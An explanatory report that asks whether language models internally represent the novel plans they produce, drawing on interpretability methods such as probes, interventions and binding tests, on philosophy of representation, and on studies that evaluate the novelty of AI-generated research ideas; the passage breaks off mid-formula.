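# Whether language models internally represent the novel plans they produce

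## What is the question, and what would count as an answer?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict each next token in an enormous body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. These models now produce proofs, algorithms and experimental designs that do not appear in their training text. Each of these outputs contains a plan in the ordinary sense, a series of steps towards a goal in which later steps rely on earlier ones. Anyone can study the plan once the model has written it, but researchers do not know in what form, if any, it existed inside the model beforehand.

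In this report, a novel plan is a sequence of steps towards a goal whose combination or central idea is absent from the prompt and, as far as anyone can check, from the training data. Researchers don't understand much of what happens inside language models, including how they produce plans. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard University, compared building them to growing tomatoes, because a gardener can water and weed the plant without knowing how it works. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of models, has mostly explained how they represent single concepts and carry out simple tasks, which are both much less complex than an original experimental design.

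### From tokens to activations and back

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token in the text so far, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, usually thousands of them, and updates it through a series of layers. This list is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Its value at one layer for one token is an activation, written h below. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network then transforms the result for each token separately.

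In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described how the residual stream changes from layer to layer in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. At the first layer the residual stream encodes little more than the identity of the current token. By the last layer, multiplying it by one fixed matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens in the layers between. They treat an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They call a direction in that space, or a single neuron, a feature if it represents one recognisable concept.

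This architecture limits where a plan could be. The number of layers is fixed, so a model can do only so much step-by-step work before it must produce a token. Longer deliberation has to pass through written reasoning, which the model generates and then takes as input. But attention can fetch any activation from an earlier position, so a plan formed at the end of the prompt would not need to be copied forward token by token. An experimenter who examines only the latest token may therefore miss it.

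The procedure does not require a plan. A model could write a coherent design by improvising, since each sentence it writes narrows what can sensibly come next. Improvisation is the rival hypothesis throughout this report, and the quality of the finished text is only weak evidence against it.

### The question in researchers' own terms

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, use rhyming couplets to ask whether models form internal representations of future outputs that causally shape what they write, in a way that no behavioural test would reveal. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, use a definition they can measure directly, under which a model plans at a given scale if an observer can decode content of that scale from its activations before the model generates it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter definition, which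 requires an early representation of a future token to influence every token leading up to it. Researchers call this latent planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give a small example in which a model that already represents *accountant* writes *an* rather than *a*.

A model must do more to represent an original experiment than to represent *accountant*, because the experiment consists of a set of relations that is new to the model.

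Gurnee and colleagues come close to stating this harder question. Their instrument, the J-lens, lists the single tokens that an activation disposes the model to produce, now or later. They discuss a list containing *spider*, *legs* and *eight* among their limitations and open questions. Such a list shows that the concepts are present, but not how the model represents which thing plays which role (binding). They also decline to claim that every sophisticated plan a model might carry out must appear in the part of its activity that the J-lens can reach.

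Whether a language model can represent an invention was already an explicit open question in 2021. That year, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* reported evidence that models track the state of simple described situations, each with a handful of objects, though the probes recovered the complete state at most 53.8% of the time. The study left for later the "coconut catapult", a device from a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In their story, a stranded islander has just invented the catapult, and the doubt is whether a system that has learned only from text could make sense of it. The story concerns the islander's invention, however, and not one that the system produced itself.

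### A valve that light opens and heat closes

Suppose someone asks a model for a small experiment in which a flow of liquid regulates itself, and the model proposes a valve that light opens and heat closes. A lamp shines on the valve and opens it, letting a reagent into a chamber, where it reacts and gives off heat. The heat overrides the light and closes the valve. When the reaction runs down, the chamber cools and the light opens the valve again, so the flow pulses on its own.

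If the roles are swapped, so that heat opens the valve and light closes it, the description still uses the same words, but nothing ever happens. The lamp holds the valve shut, so no reagent arrives and no heat develops.

Before writing its first sentence, the model might hold any of the following, or none of it.

| Content held in advance | In the valve case | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
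| The topic | Something about controlling a flow | Whether the device is a valve, a float or a pump |
| The ingredients | Light, heat, a valve, a reagent | Whether light or heat does the opening |
| The relations | Light opens the valve, heat closes it | Where the heat comes from, and why the flow pulses |
| The whole ordered plan | Lamp, opening, reaction, heat, closing, cooling, repeat | Only the wording |

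A model that represented only the topic before it began writing could still produce the full design. It might write "a valve that light opens" and only afterward select something to close it.

Evidence about one row of the table does not carry over to the rows below it. Pochinkov and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct the next paragraph from a small model's activations at the paragraph break, and had another language model grade the results. The reconstruction was in a related general subject area or better in 76% of cases, but shared details with some supporting facts in only 3%. A second method, which inserted the activations into a copy of the model without the preceding text and had it generate from there, reached 15% on the same measure of detail. The grading was strict, since even text that the model regenerated from the full context passed that measure only 79% of the time,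 but the gap between topic and detail is far too wide for strict grading to explain.

### New to what, and new in what way

Whether a plan is new depends on what it is compared with. The valve might be new to the prompt, if the request mentioned no such device; new to the training data; or new to humanity, if no engineer has ever sketched one. *Creative Priming* (2026) uses the philosopher Margaret Boden's related distinction between ideas that are new to the individual who has them and ideas that are new in the history of human thought. It argues that historical novelty is nearly impossible to validate outside a narrow set of known open problems whose solutions people can check, while validating novelty to the individual requires only a record of what the model has produced before. It adds that the gap between the two shrinks as models learn from more of what humanity has written.

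Novelty to humanity matters least, though, for the question of internal representation. A patent for the valve that was never in the training text has no effect on the model's activations. If the patent was in the training text, the model might recall the design whole instead of assembling it. Checking the model's past outputs does not rule this out, because a model may have read a design many times without ever writing it down. The plan must at least be new relative to the prompt. If the request already contains the words "light opens it and heat closes it", an activation that encodes them shows only that the model represents what it has read.

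Training data can be checked only for the few models whose developers publish it, and even then the usual check is of wording. *Interrupting the Loop* (2026) looked for four-word sequences in generated text that were absent from the training corpus of OLMo-2, an open model. A method that periodically changes the subject during generation roughly doubled the novelty of the text on this measure. But at the level of ideas, the method showed no detectable advantage over ordinary sampling, either inside a generation loop or in searches with verified answers. New word sequences are easy to produce, so counting them is a poor way to judge whether a plan is new.

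A plan can be new because it combines known concepts in a new way or because it uses a new concept. The valve design is the first kind. Any capable model has encountered light, heat, valves and feedback many times, and it needs a way to represent how they fit together in this design. The design would be the second kind if it depended on a property of the valve's gel that no text has named, and every later step relied on that property. The model would then need an internal representation of the property itself, possibly a direction in activation space that previously had no particular meaning. Evidence that a model can combine known concepts would not show that it can represent a new one, and a tool that describes activations using a fixed list of familiar concepts might well miss the new concept.

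### When an internal state counts as a representation

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) cites the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that machine-learning researchers apply the word *representation* to essentially any causal step between a network's input and its output, so that the word explains nothing. On that usage, the answer for the valve is trivially yes, because something in the activations caused the text.

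Yetman proposes four conditions that are together enough for a state R inside a system to represent a feature z, while staying neutral on whether each is necessary. R must carry information about z. The system must be able to exploit that information. Exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to z, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances. And R must play a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Information here has its technical sense of mutual information,

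I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z),

where H(R) measures how uncertain the value of R is, and H(R | z) how uncertain it remains once z is known. The quantity is zero when the two are independent, and any positive value satisfies the condition, so the condition is very easy to meet. Yetman's map of Toronto makes the remaining ones vivid. The map carries information about the streets, and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A walker who steers by the map exploits the street information. Nobody's navigation depends on the ink, so the map does not represent the ink.

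*Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation across several disciplines, allows an internal state to stand in for something unreal, such as an imagined unicorn, so the fact that a planned device does not exist is no obstacle by itself. Plans raise a subtler difficulty. Yetman's account covers states that are supposed to fit the world, as a map does, and a footnote sets aside states that the world is supposed to fit, as a goal or an intention does. A plan seems to belong with the second kind. If a model plans a new valve, there is no actual valve for the activation to correlate with. Experimenters can correlate the activation with the text that the model goes on to write, but the activation helps to cause that text. The test therefore examines how a state relates to its own effects, which is a reason to rely mainly on the causal conditions and not much on correlation.

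Philosophers also expect that a representation can be wrong. If a badly lit horse triggers the internal state that dogs usually trigger, a theory of representation has to explain why the state means *dog* and is wrong, rather than meaning *dog or badly lit horse*. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) reviews the common answer, which is that a state's content depends on its function, including both its history of successful use and how downstream parts of the system use it now. The historical part of this answer is hard to apply to a novel plan, because a state that occurs for the first time has no record of success. The natural reply is that the plan's parts (light, heat, opening, closing) do have histories, and the plan gets its content from those parts and their arrangement. If that is right, the philosophical question about new combinations becomes an empirical one about binding.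 The solution is less obvious for a genuinely new concept.

A more sceptical philosophical paper, *Are language models rational?* (2024), argues that a model's internal states should be judged only by how well they model the training text, not by whether they are true, so arguably none of them is a belief. The paper distinguishes this from the claim that the states represent nothing. A plan does not have to be a belief, so the valve question still makes sense even if the argument is right.

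On these accounts, finding information in a network is not enough to show that the network represents it, and experiments also differ in which of the two they show. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, observes that claims about what a network "represents" range from extracting a correlated signal to steering the network by editing it. For a novel plan, three standards are worth separating: that information about the plan is present, that the model uses it, and that it preserves the plan's structure.

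### Is the information present?

The usual instrument is a linear probe, a small classifier trained on activations. In its simplest form it computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the activation, w a list of weights of the same length, b a single number, and p the probability the probe assigns to some fact. For the valve, an experimenter would collect many requests for self-regulating devices and record the activation at the end of each prompt, before the answer begins. The label is 1 if the model goes on to write that light opens the device and 0 if it writes that heat does. Training adjusts w and b until p matches the labels. If the probe then predicts well on new requests, information about the coming design is linearly readable from h. For more than two possible outcomes, the probe replaces the sigmoid with its generalization, the softmax, which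 Ma and Rui use to predict which rhyme word is coming.

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) treat this kind of success as sufficient in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. They trained slightly larger probes on activations from the prompt to predict properties of the upcoming response, including its length, the number of reasoning steps and the animal chosen as a story's main character. The probes did better than random guessing, and the researchers concluded that the models plan part of the response as soon as they have read the prompt.

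That inference is too quick, because what a model will write can often be predicted from the prompt alone. Anyone who reads "explain briefly" can guess that the reply will be short. In the valve case, requests that mention a greenhouse may tend to get designs in which light opens the valve, so a probe could score well by detecting mentions of a greenhouse. Pochinkov and colleagues warn that a sufficiently complex probe may infer from correlations a plan that is not there.

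The remedy is a baseline that uses only the text of the prompt. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a typical one, built for a probe that detects unsafe requests. Each prompt is turned into a list of word counts, with rare words weighted more heavily than common ones, and the same kind of classifier as the probe is trained on these counts instead of the activations. Only the amount by which the probe outperforms this baseline is evidence about the model.

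Probes on a model's activations may do only slightly better than text features. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a probe that predicts with 98.2% accuracy whether a question falls after the end of the model's training data, but text features alone reach 94.0 to 95.2%, mostly because the question mentions a year. Activations improved predictions of whether the model would answer correctly by about 3 percentage points or less, which is within the noise, and predictions of whether it would refuse or make something up by 7.4 points, several times the noise. The last result makes sense because the model itself determines whether it refuses, so its activations are the best place to look for signs of it.

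Simple baselines other than word counts can also rival a probe. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had small models write the conclusions of logical arguments and tried to predict, before the answer began, whether the conclusion would be right. Four simple measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every probe when tested on new kinds of argument. Imbalanced data can also make a probe look better than it is. In the task studied in *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), an assistant should speak up at roughly 13% of moments in a conversation, so a probe that always predicted silence would be right about 87% of the time.

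Before the answer begins, the activations are a function of the prompt and the model's fixed weights, so a capable enough reader with both could work out everything the activations contain. Beating a text baseline therefore never shows that information is absent from the prompt. The margin gives a rough measure of how much of the work the model has already done and left in a form that a simple classifier can pick up. This is the right quantity to measure for a plan, provided nobody mistakes a weak baseline for a strong one. A classifier that counts words can't design a valve, so a probe could beat it by a wide margin by reading a good summary of the request rather than a plan.

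### Does the model use it?

An activation can contain information that the model never uses. For example, attention copies information forward from earlier tokens, and the copy may be readable at a position where no later layer uses it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cautions more generally that being able to decode information from a model does not show that the model uses it. To test whether it does, experimenters intervene by deliberately changing an activation and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

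Ma and Rui show the difference most clearly. They gave models from three families the first line of a rhyming couplet and probed the activation at the line break for the word that would end the second line. The probe succeeded in the largest model of each family. They then replaced that activation with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched Gemma-3-27B's second line to the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, although replacing the activation at the rhyme word itself worked well. Those two models had the information at the line break but used information from elsewhere to produce the rhyme. All three models therefore planned at the line break by the standard of Dong and colleagues, but only Gemma did by the causal standard.

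Editing an activation should change the output in the specific way the experimenter predicted. Damaging an activation will usually alter the output somehow, so garbled text proves little. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* offers a good model of a specific prediction. If an experimenter shifts the activation until a probe overestimates how high a mug stands, the robot should reach for the mug as though it stood higher. For the valve, an experimenter would edit the activation at the end of the prompt so that it represents heat as what opens the valve, then check whether the model writes a text in which heat opens the valve and the rest of the apparatus is rearranged to suit.

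A common test of whether a model needs some information is to delete from the activation the one direction that a probe found, h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ, where ŵ is that direction scaled to length one. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that a large fall in performance after this deletion does not prove that the model needed the information, and that the absence of a fall does not prove that it didn't. Suppose the activation stores the same fact y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a newly trained probe reads y perfectly from what remains, and whether the model's performance falls depends on which copy it uses. In the small sequence models that Jiang tested, a new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. When Jiang kept deleting directions until no linear probe could beat chance, two pretrained models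 lost 0.71 and 0.89 of their relative accuracy, although the deleted representations had previously looked unused. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced relative accuracy by less than 0.03.

A network's later layers can also undo an intervention. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a model at a single layer had an effect there, but the effect faded within a few layers and the model's behaviour did not change. Steering across a range of layers did change the output. So when an intervention doesn't change behaviour, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the representation, and a probe's failure to find a representation is similarly weak evidence that it is absent. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) used nonlinear probes to look for distant future states in a small model, and reported the results as inconclusive about long-horizon planning. Most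 failures to find a plan are probably inconclusive too.

Behaviour can also hide information that a model has. Villuri and colleagues asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered YES every time. A probe on its activations nonetheless separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.964. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random valid case above a random invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing. The gap between the model's output scores for YES and NO ranked the conclusions almost as well, at 0.887, but a constant bias towards YES kept this from showing in its answers. Before claiming that something exists only inside a model, researchers should check the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs.

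### Does it keep its structure?

Light, heat, open and close can all be present, and all matter to the output, without the activation saying which goes with which. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, explain the problem with sequences of numbers. If a network encodes 2, 1, 7 by adding up one vector for each number, the result is identical to its encoding of 2, 7, 1. Giving every combination of item and position a vector of its own would restore the difference, but for natural language the number of vectors seems hopelessly large. Their preferred solution, which goes back to older work on tensor products, multiplies each item (the filler) by a vector for its role and then adds:

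encoding = Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ.

The symbol ⊗ stands for the outer product, a table of every number in f times every number in r. Written this way, the working valve and the dead one come apart:

- light ⊗ opener + heat ⊗ closer
- heat ⊗ opener + light ⊗ closer

A plain sum of the four vectors would be the same for both. The product form can also represent new combinations, because a network that has a vector for *light* and a vector for *opener* can bind them the first time they appear together, with no new vocabulary.

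Zhang and McCoy tested whether real activations have this form, using sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". Across three language models, the formula accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the activation at the full stop. That is a reasonably good fit for such a rigid equation, though every sentence had the same three-part structure.

Controls for binding have to hold the words constant. Villuri and colleagues built some of their invalid conclusions by swapping roles within the valid one, so both used identical words. A probe given only the conclusion scored 0.592, little better than guessing, while a probe given the full problem scored 0.915. Some of what that small model computed must therefore depend on who does what to whom. However, there were only 46 role swaps, and probes can't show whether a model uses the information they detect.

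Interventions can provide causal evidence. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), the prompt pairs each of two entities with an attribute, then ends with a question about one of them. The hypothesis is that the model tags each pair and answers by matching tags. To test this, the experimenters subtract the average activation for one tag, add the average for the other, and check whether the model now gives the other entity's attribute. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that moving an activation across a small subspace changes which attribute the model predicts, with sharp boundaries between bindings.

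*A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) applies the idea to the part of a model's activity that the J-lens reads, and its controls would suit the valve well. The experimenters push an entity towards the role of agent and measure how far the model's preference shifts between two sentences that differ in who does what. They average over both word orders to cancel any preference for whatever comes first, and they repeat the push at the same strength with a concept that has no role to play. To guard against the failure seen in *Stories in Space*, they interpret a null result only if the push moves the model's behaviour by a set minimum.

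In all of these binding tests, the prompt already contains the relation, such as who sees whom or which attribute belongs to which entity, and the experiment tests whether the model keeps track of it. In the valve example, the request mentions neither light nor heat, so the model has to generate the relation as well as keep track of it. A mechanism that binds what the model reads could presumably also bind what it generates, but that is an inference. To test it, an experimenter would have to find the binding in the activations before the model writes any of the answer, swap the two roles there, and check whether the proposed apparatus changes to match. To meet the standard in the bottom row of the table, the later steps would also have to change as the new mechanism requires. For example, the lamp would be switched off where it used to be on, because a plan in which light opens the valve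 needs a different procedure from one in which heat opens it.

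## Do language models produce novel scientific plans, and what do such tests show?

A model's finished plans are much easier to examine than its activations, and several groups have tested whether those plans are new. The earliest large tests relied on human experts' opinions.

### Expert reviews before and after the work

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 researchers who study language technology to write one research proposal each. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now long surpassed, wrote proposals on the same topics. Every proposal followed the same template, which included a method and a step-by-step experiment plan, and a language model rewrote them all in a uniform style so that reviewers could not recognise the machine's prose. Seventy-nine experts scored the proposals without knowing who had written them. On a scale from 1 to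 10, the model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The difference was statistically significant whether the analysis treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point.

The human ideas were probably not the experts' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it at about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The reviewers also often disagreed. Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two halves and compared how they sorted strong ideas from weak ones. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, and chance would give 50%. By the same measure, agreement is 71.9% for papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, where reviewers can see results.

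Unlike the human proposals, the model's were also selected from a large pool. The agent generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and then ranked those to pick the best. Filtering on that scale can yield an impressive idea even if the agent mostly repeats itself, so the novelty scores reflect both the agent's ideas and the filtering.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 experts carry out randomly assigned proposals, 24 from the model and 19 from people. Each expert spent about 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. After execution, the novelty score of the model's ideas fell from 5.78 to 4.73, while that of the human ideas barely changed, from 4.91 to 4.90. The effectiveness score of the model's ideas fell from an expected 6.00 to 4.13 once reviewers could see the results.

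The experts could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method, so the ideas stayed the same. Part of the model's early advantage in novelty must therefore have come from how its proposals read. With only 43 projects, the remaining differences between the two groups were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that human ideas were better in the end.

A proposal may read well and then disappoint because the model had the right topic and ingredients but had not worked out how they fit together, or because it had worked out a complete plan that was wrong. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

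### Many ideas, few recipes

A model's ideas can each look new on their own but all follow one pattern. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, looked for such patterns, starting from 11,683 papers from machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a language model extracted the central idea and identified four to eight earlier papers that could have led to it. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then proposed their own ideas based on the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine, sorted every idea by motivation and method, using seven categories for each.

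The most common motivation among the models was to build a bridge between separate lines of work. It accounted for between 47.1% and 64.2% of their ideas, depending on the model, and for 12.1% of the human ones. Chen and colleagues summarised the spread with normalized entropy,

H = −(1 / log₂ 7) Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of ideas in a category. H is 1 if the seven categories are equally common and 0 if every idea falls into one of them. Human motivations scored 0.926, and the models scored from 0.550 to 0.758.

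The researchers looked more closely at two of the models and found that *integrate* was the main verb in 34.2% of the one-sentence summaries of their ideas, compared with 2.35% for people's ideas. *Replace* was more common for people's ideas, at 9.13% compared with 0.92% for the models'. When the researchers let two models reason at length before answering, the pattern became stronger. For the small model Qwen3-8B, the share of bridging ideas rose from 49.7% to 71.1%.

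The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The human ideas had all passed peer review, and their authors knew far more than a handful of abstracts. The models were also told to look for gaps across the papers, which is close to asking for bridging. But they still preferred bridging when the prompt was worded differently, and giving two models fuller summaries of the earlier papers did not bring them closer to the human pattern.

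The valve that light opens and heat closes is also a bridging idea. A model could produce it by combining research on light-sensitive gels with research on heat-sensitive gels, as it combines other topics, without first inferring that the combination would make the flow pulse.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how detailed the agreement is between models and human researchers. Agents running on six models searched a body of literature that ended in 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of AI and computing. A judge model compared these with papers published in 2026 on five aspects: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Matches on rare features counted for more than matches on common ones. On average, the proposals agreed with the 2026 papers 18% as much as those papers agreed with one another. The proposals matched the papers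 on problems and motivations far more often than on approaches and research plans.

A proposal that matches no human paper isn't necessarily a failure, since it could be a good plan that no person has thought of. To check, Zhong and colleagues asked experts to review proposals blind, and the ones whose ideas no human paper shared did worst. Most of them seem to have been weak ideas rather than discoveries people had overlooked. The human researchers did have an advantage, because they could read other work from 2026 as it came out.

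### Scoring novelty automatically

Expert reviews are slow and expensive, so many evaluations use a language model to judge novelty instead. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) introduces RINoBench, a benchmark for testing such judges. It contains 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR, with novelty scores from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel) derived from the original reviews. It includes only papers on which the reviewers largely agreed. Seven models predicted each idea's score from the idea and summaries of related work.

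The main measure was macro-averaged F1, the average of the F1 values for the five possible scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. The F1 for each score combines how often the model was right when it gave that score with how many of the ideas that deserved that score it found. GPT-5 did best with 17.2, but picking scores at random would get about 18.5 on the same ideas. GPT-5 was off by 0.93 points on average, while answering 3 every time would be off by 0.86. No model correctly identified any idea as not novel.

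The models' written justifications were much better than their scores, and mostly raised the same points as the human reviewers. *Think-Probe-Respond (2026)* tested six models on the same benchmark, including newer ones such as Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, and again found that scores clustered strongly towards the middle of the scale.

Model judges do even worse on text that models wrote. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, compared research questions written by models with questions taken from recent papers. Model judges rated the generated questions as highly novel, but human experts preferred the ones from the papers. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) found that small changes to the judge's prompt can greatly change its accuracy, and that the effect is larger when the ideas being compared include generated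 ones. A novelty score from a model is therefore poor evidence that a plan is new.

An alternative is to count word sequences that never occur in the training data. Nonsense scores well on such a count, so Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, combined it with a measure of quality:

novelty = 2oq / (o + q).

Here o is the fraction of word sequences of a given length (four, five or six) that do not appear in the training data, and q is a quality score between 0 and 1 from a model judge. The formula is the harmonic mean of o and q, which is low if either is low. For example, gibberish with o = 1 and q = 0.1 gets 0.18, while the ordinary average would be 0.55.

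Padmakumar and colleagues applied the formula to open models with publicly searchable training data. One task was to solve a practical problem with everyday objects, which is fairly close to writing a plan. When the formula used five-word sequences, human solutions scored 0.73 on average, and those of OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model, scored 0.56. The model's wording was nearly as new as the humans' (o was 0.56 against 0.60), but its solutions were of much lower quality (0.62 against 0.91). The version published at ICLR in 2026, *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, added newer and larger models. Scores rose with model size and with further training after pretraining, mainly because quality improved.

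*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG (2024)* points out that new wording is at best an upper limit on new meaning, because copied text repeats an old meaning and newly worded text may too. Swapping *light* and *heat* in the valve design would hardly change o, so the quality judge alone would have to detect that one device pulses and the other never starts.

For creative writing, counting word sequences is an even worse guide than a model judge. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, collected 7,542 annotations from 26 expert writers and found that model judges' ratings fitted expert preferences better than a measure based on word sequences did. *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* instead searches the whole training data for passages with a similar meaning. This comes closer to testing whether a plan is new, but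 a passage about another light-driven valve could resemble the new design in meaning and still lack its mechanism.

### Plans that meet an experiment

Experiments avoid some of these problems, because a result doesn't depend on how persuasively someone wrote the proposal. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested Station, a simulated research community. Six agents, running on models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, choose their own research directions, run experiments in code and publish papers for one another to read. A supervising agent discourages them from abandoning a direction too early. The agents must also review their work at regular intervals from the standpoint of an outside expert.

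Du and Chung gave the agents the main question from each of three recent ICLR papers and the materials to investigate it, but withheld the results and cut off web access. Before running the agents, they divided each paper's results into ten to twelve findings. A finding counted as recovered only if the final report stated it and backed it with evidence. Station recovered 62.7% of the findings on average, compared with 15.4% for OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2 and between 14.4% and 20.6% for versions of AI Scientist-v2. These other systems had at least as much time for experiments as Station.

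One of the three papers is about whether a game-playing network with no built-in planner forms internal plans. Station's agents recovered 99.1% of the paper's findings from probes, 63.9% of those about how the plans develop and 60.5% of those from interventions. They missed the finding that the network plans forwards from the boxes it has to push and backwards from their targets at the same time. One of the paper's authors rated 24 further proposals from the agents and gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly for dwelling on minor details.

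The rediscovery tests use results that are already known, but the agents also worked on two questions without a paper to match, and one result appears to be new. It concerns subliminal learning, in which one model passes a preference (for cats, say) to another through training data that consists only of numbers. In a setting where this transfer failed, the agents found that they could restore it by adjusting only the early layers of the second model. In follow-up tests by Du and Chung, the measured preference for cats was 30.2% when only the early layers were adjusted, compared with 4.4% when all layers were adjusted and 5.7% before any training. The effect also appeared for four other animals.

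OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) tested GPT-5's proposals in a real laboratory. Working with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, OpenAI asked the model to make molecular cloning, a standard way of copying DNA, more efficient. According to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025), human scientists carried out the model's suggestions and gave it the results, and the model then proposed the next round. Efficiency rose by a factor of 79, through what OpenAI calls a novel mechanism.

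A gain of that size is much better evidence that a plan works than any reviewer's score, but it is weaker evidence about where the plan came from. The model received results after every round, so the final procedure may not have existed in any form when the work began. The same applies to Station, where a finding emerges from hundreds of rounds of messages, experiments and internal papers, and a single activation may never have represented it.

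### Had the model already seen the idea?

Contamination, the presence of a test's answers in a model's training data, can make recall look like invention. The usual safeguard is to test a model on work published after its training data ends. This can still miss contamination, because researchers often describe results in talks, drafts or code long before publication.

Du and Chung acknowledge this problem for Station. Their models' training data ends between January 2025 and January 2026, and the earliest of the three papers appeared in April 2025, so some of the agents may have seen it in training. But Du and Chung point out that asking the models directly did not produce most of the findings, and that a recalled finding without experimental support would not have counted. The other systems also did poorly. These points make pure recall unlikely. An agent could still have used a faint memory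 of the paper to choose its next experiment, and that choice is a large part of what makes research hard.

If contamination drove the results in *IdeaTaste*, the newest models should have come closest to the 2026 papers, since those papers might have been in their training data. Zhong and colleagues found instead that the two models trained before 2026 produced more matches. This suggests that contamination did not drive the results, but the comparison was not controlled because the six models differ in many other ways.

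Sometimes the possible source of a model's plan is not public. For example, a laboratory might discuss an unpublished valve design with a commercial model, and the model's developer might later announce a very similar valve as the model's own invention.

Evidence of where the idea for the announced valve came from would be in the training records, the instructions people gave the model and the model's logs. Nobody outside the company could settle the question by studying the valve, because the laboratory's design might have leaked into the training data, an employee might have guided the model towards it, or the model might have arrived at the same design independently, as two inventors can.

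Du and Chung note that recent AI systems have also solved major mathematical problems. Famous open problems protect better against contamination, because someone would almost certainly have noticed a solution in the training data.

### From a new text back to the process behind it

A model could have produced the valve design through several quite different processes, even if the device works and a search of the training data finds no similar design.

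| Process | In the valve case | What outputs could show against it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The model rewords an obscure patent | A thorough search of the training data finds no such device |
| A standard recipe | The model joins two familiar materials, as it does for most requests | Its ideas for other requests do not follow the recipe |
| Many attempts and a filter | One draft in thousands works, and someone keeps it | Most single drafts work |
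| Improvisation | The model writes that light opens the valve, then finds something to close it | Early choices reliably suit later steps, which counts only against careless improvisation |
| A partial plan | The model starts with light and heat, and assigns their roles while writing | Nothing decisive |
| A complete plan | The model has the whole cycle before the first word | Early and late steps often clash, though a bad plan could explain that too |

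These processes can mix, and a model may well use different ones for different requests. Output tests can rule out the first three reasonably well, but they are bad at distinguishing between the others, which are the ones that matter for internal representation.

In *Alien Science* (2026), Artiles, Weiss and colleagues show how little planning a new combination of ideas requires. They broke 7,339 papers about language models into about 2,500 recurring building blocks, then trained GPT-2, a small and very old language model, to predict which block comes next in a paper. From 10,000 generated combinations, they kept the 300 that best balanced being coherent with being unlikely to occur to a typical researcher. Gemini 3 Flash then turned each of these into a readable research idea.

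Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro were each asked 300 times to choose new and feasible combinations from the same list, and they repeatedly chose from a narrow set. The write-ups of the small model's combinations were further from existing papers. No human rated the ideas, so they may not be good. The small model handled only labels for building blocks, a filter supplied much of the novelty, and Gemini received each combination in its prompt. The finished text could therefore be new even if no component planned the research it describes.

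The difficulty would remain with perfect data about a model's behaviour. A language model assigns a text the probability

p(text | prompt) = ∏ₜ p(tokenₜ | prompt, earlier tokens),

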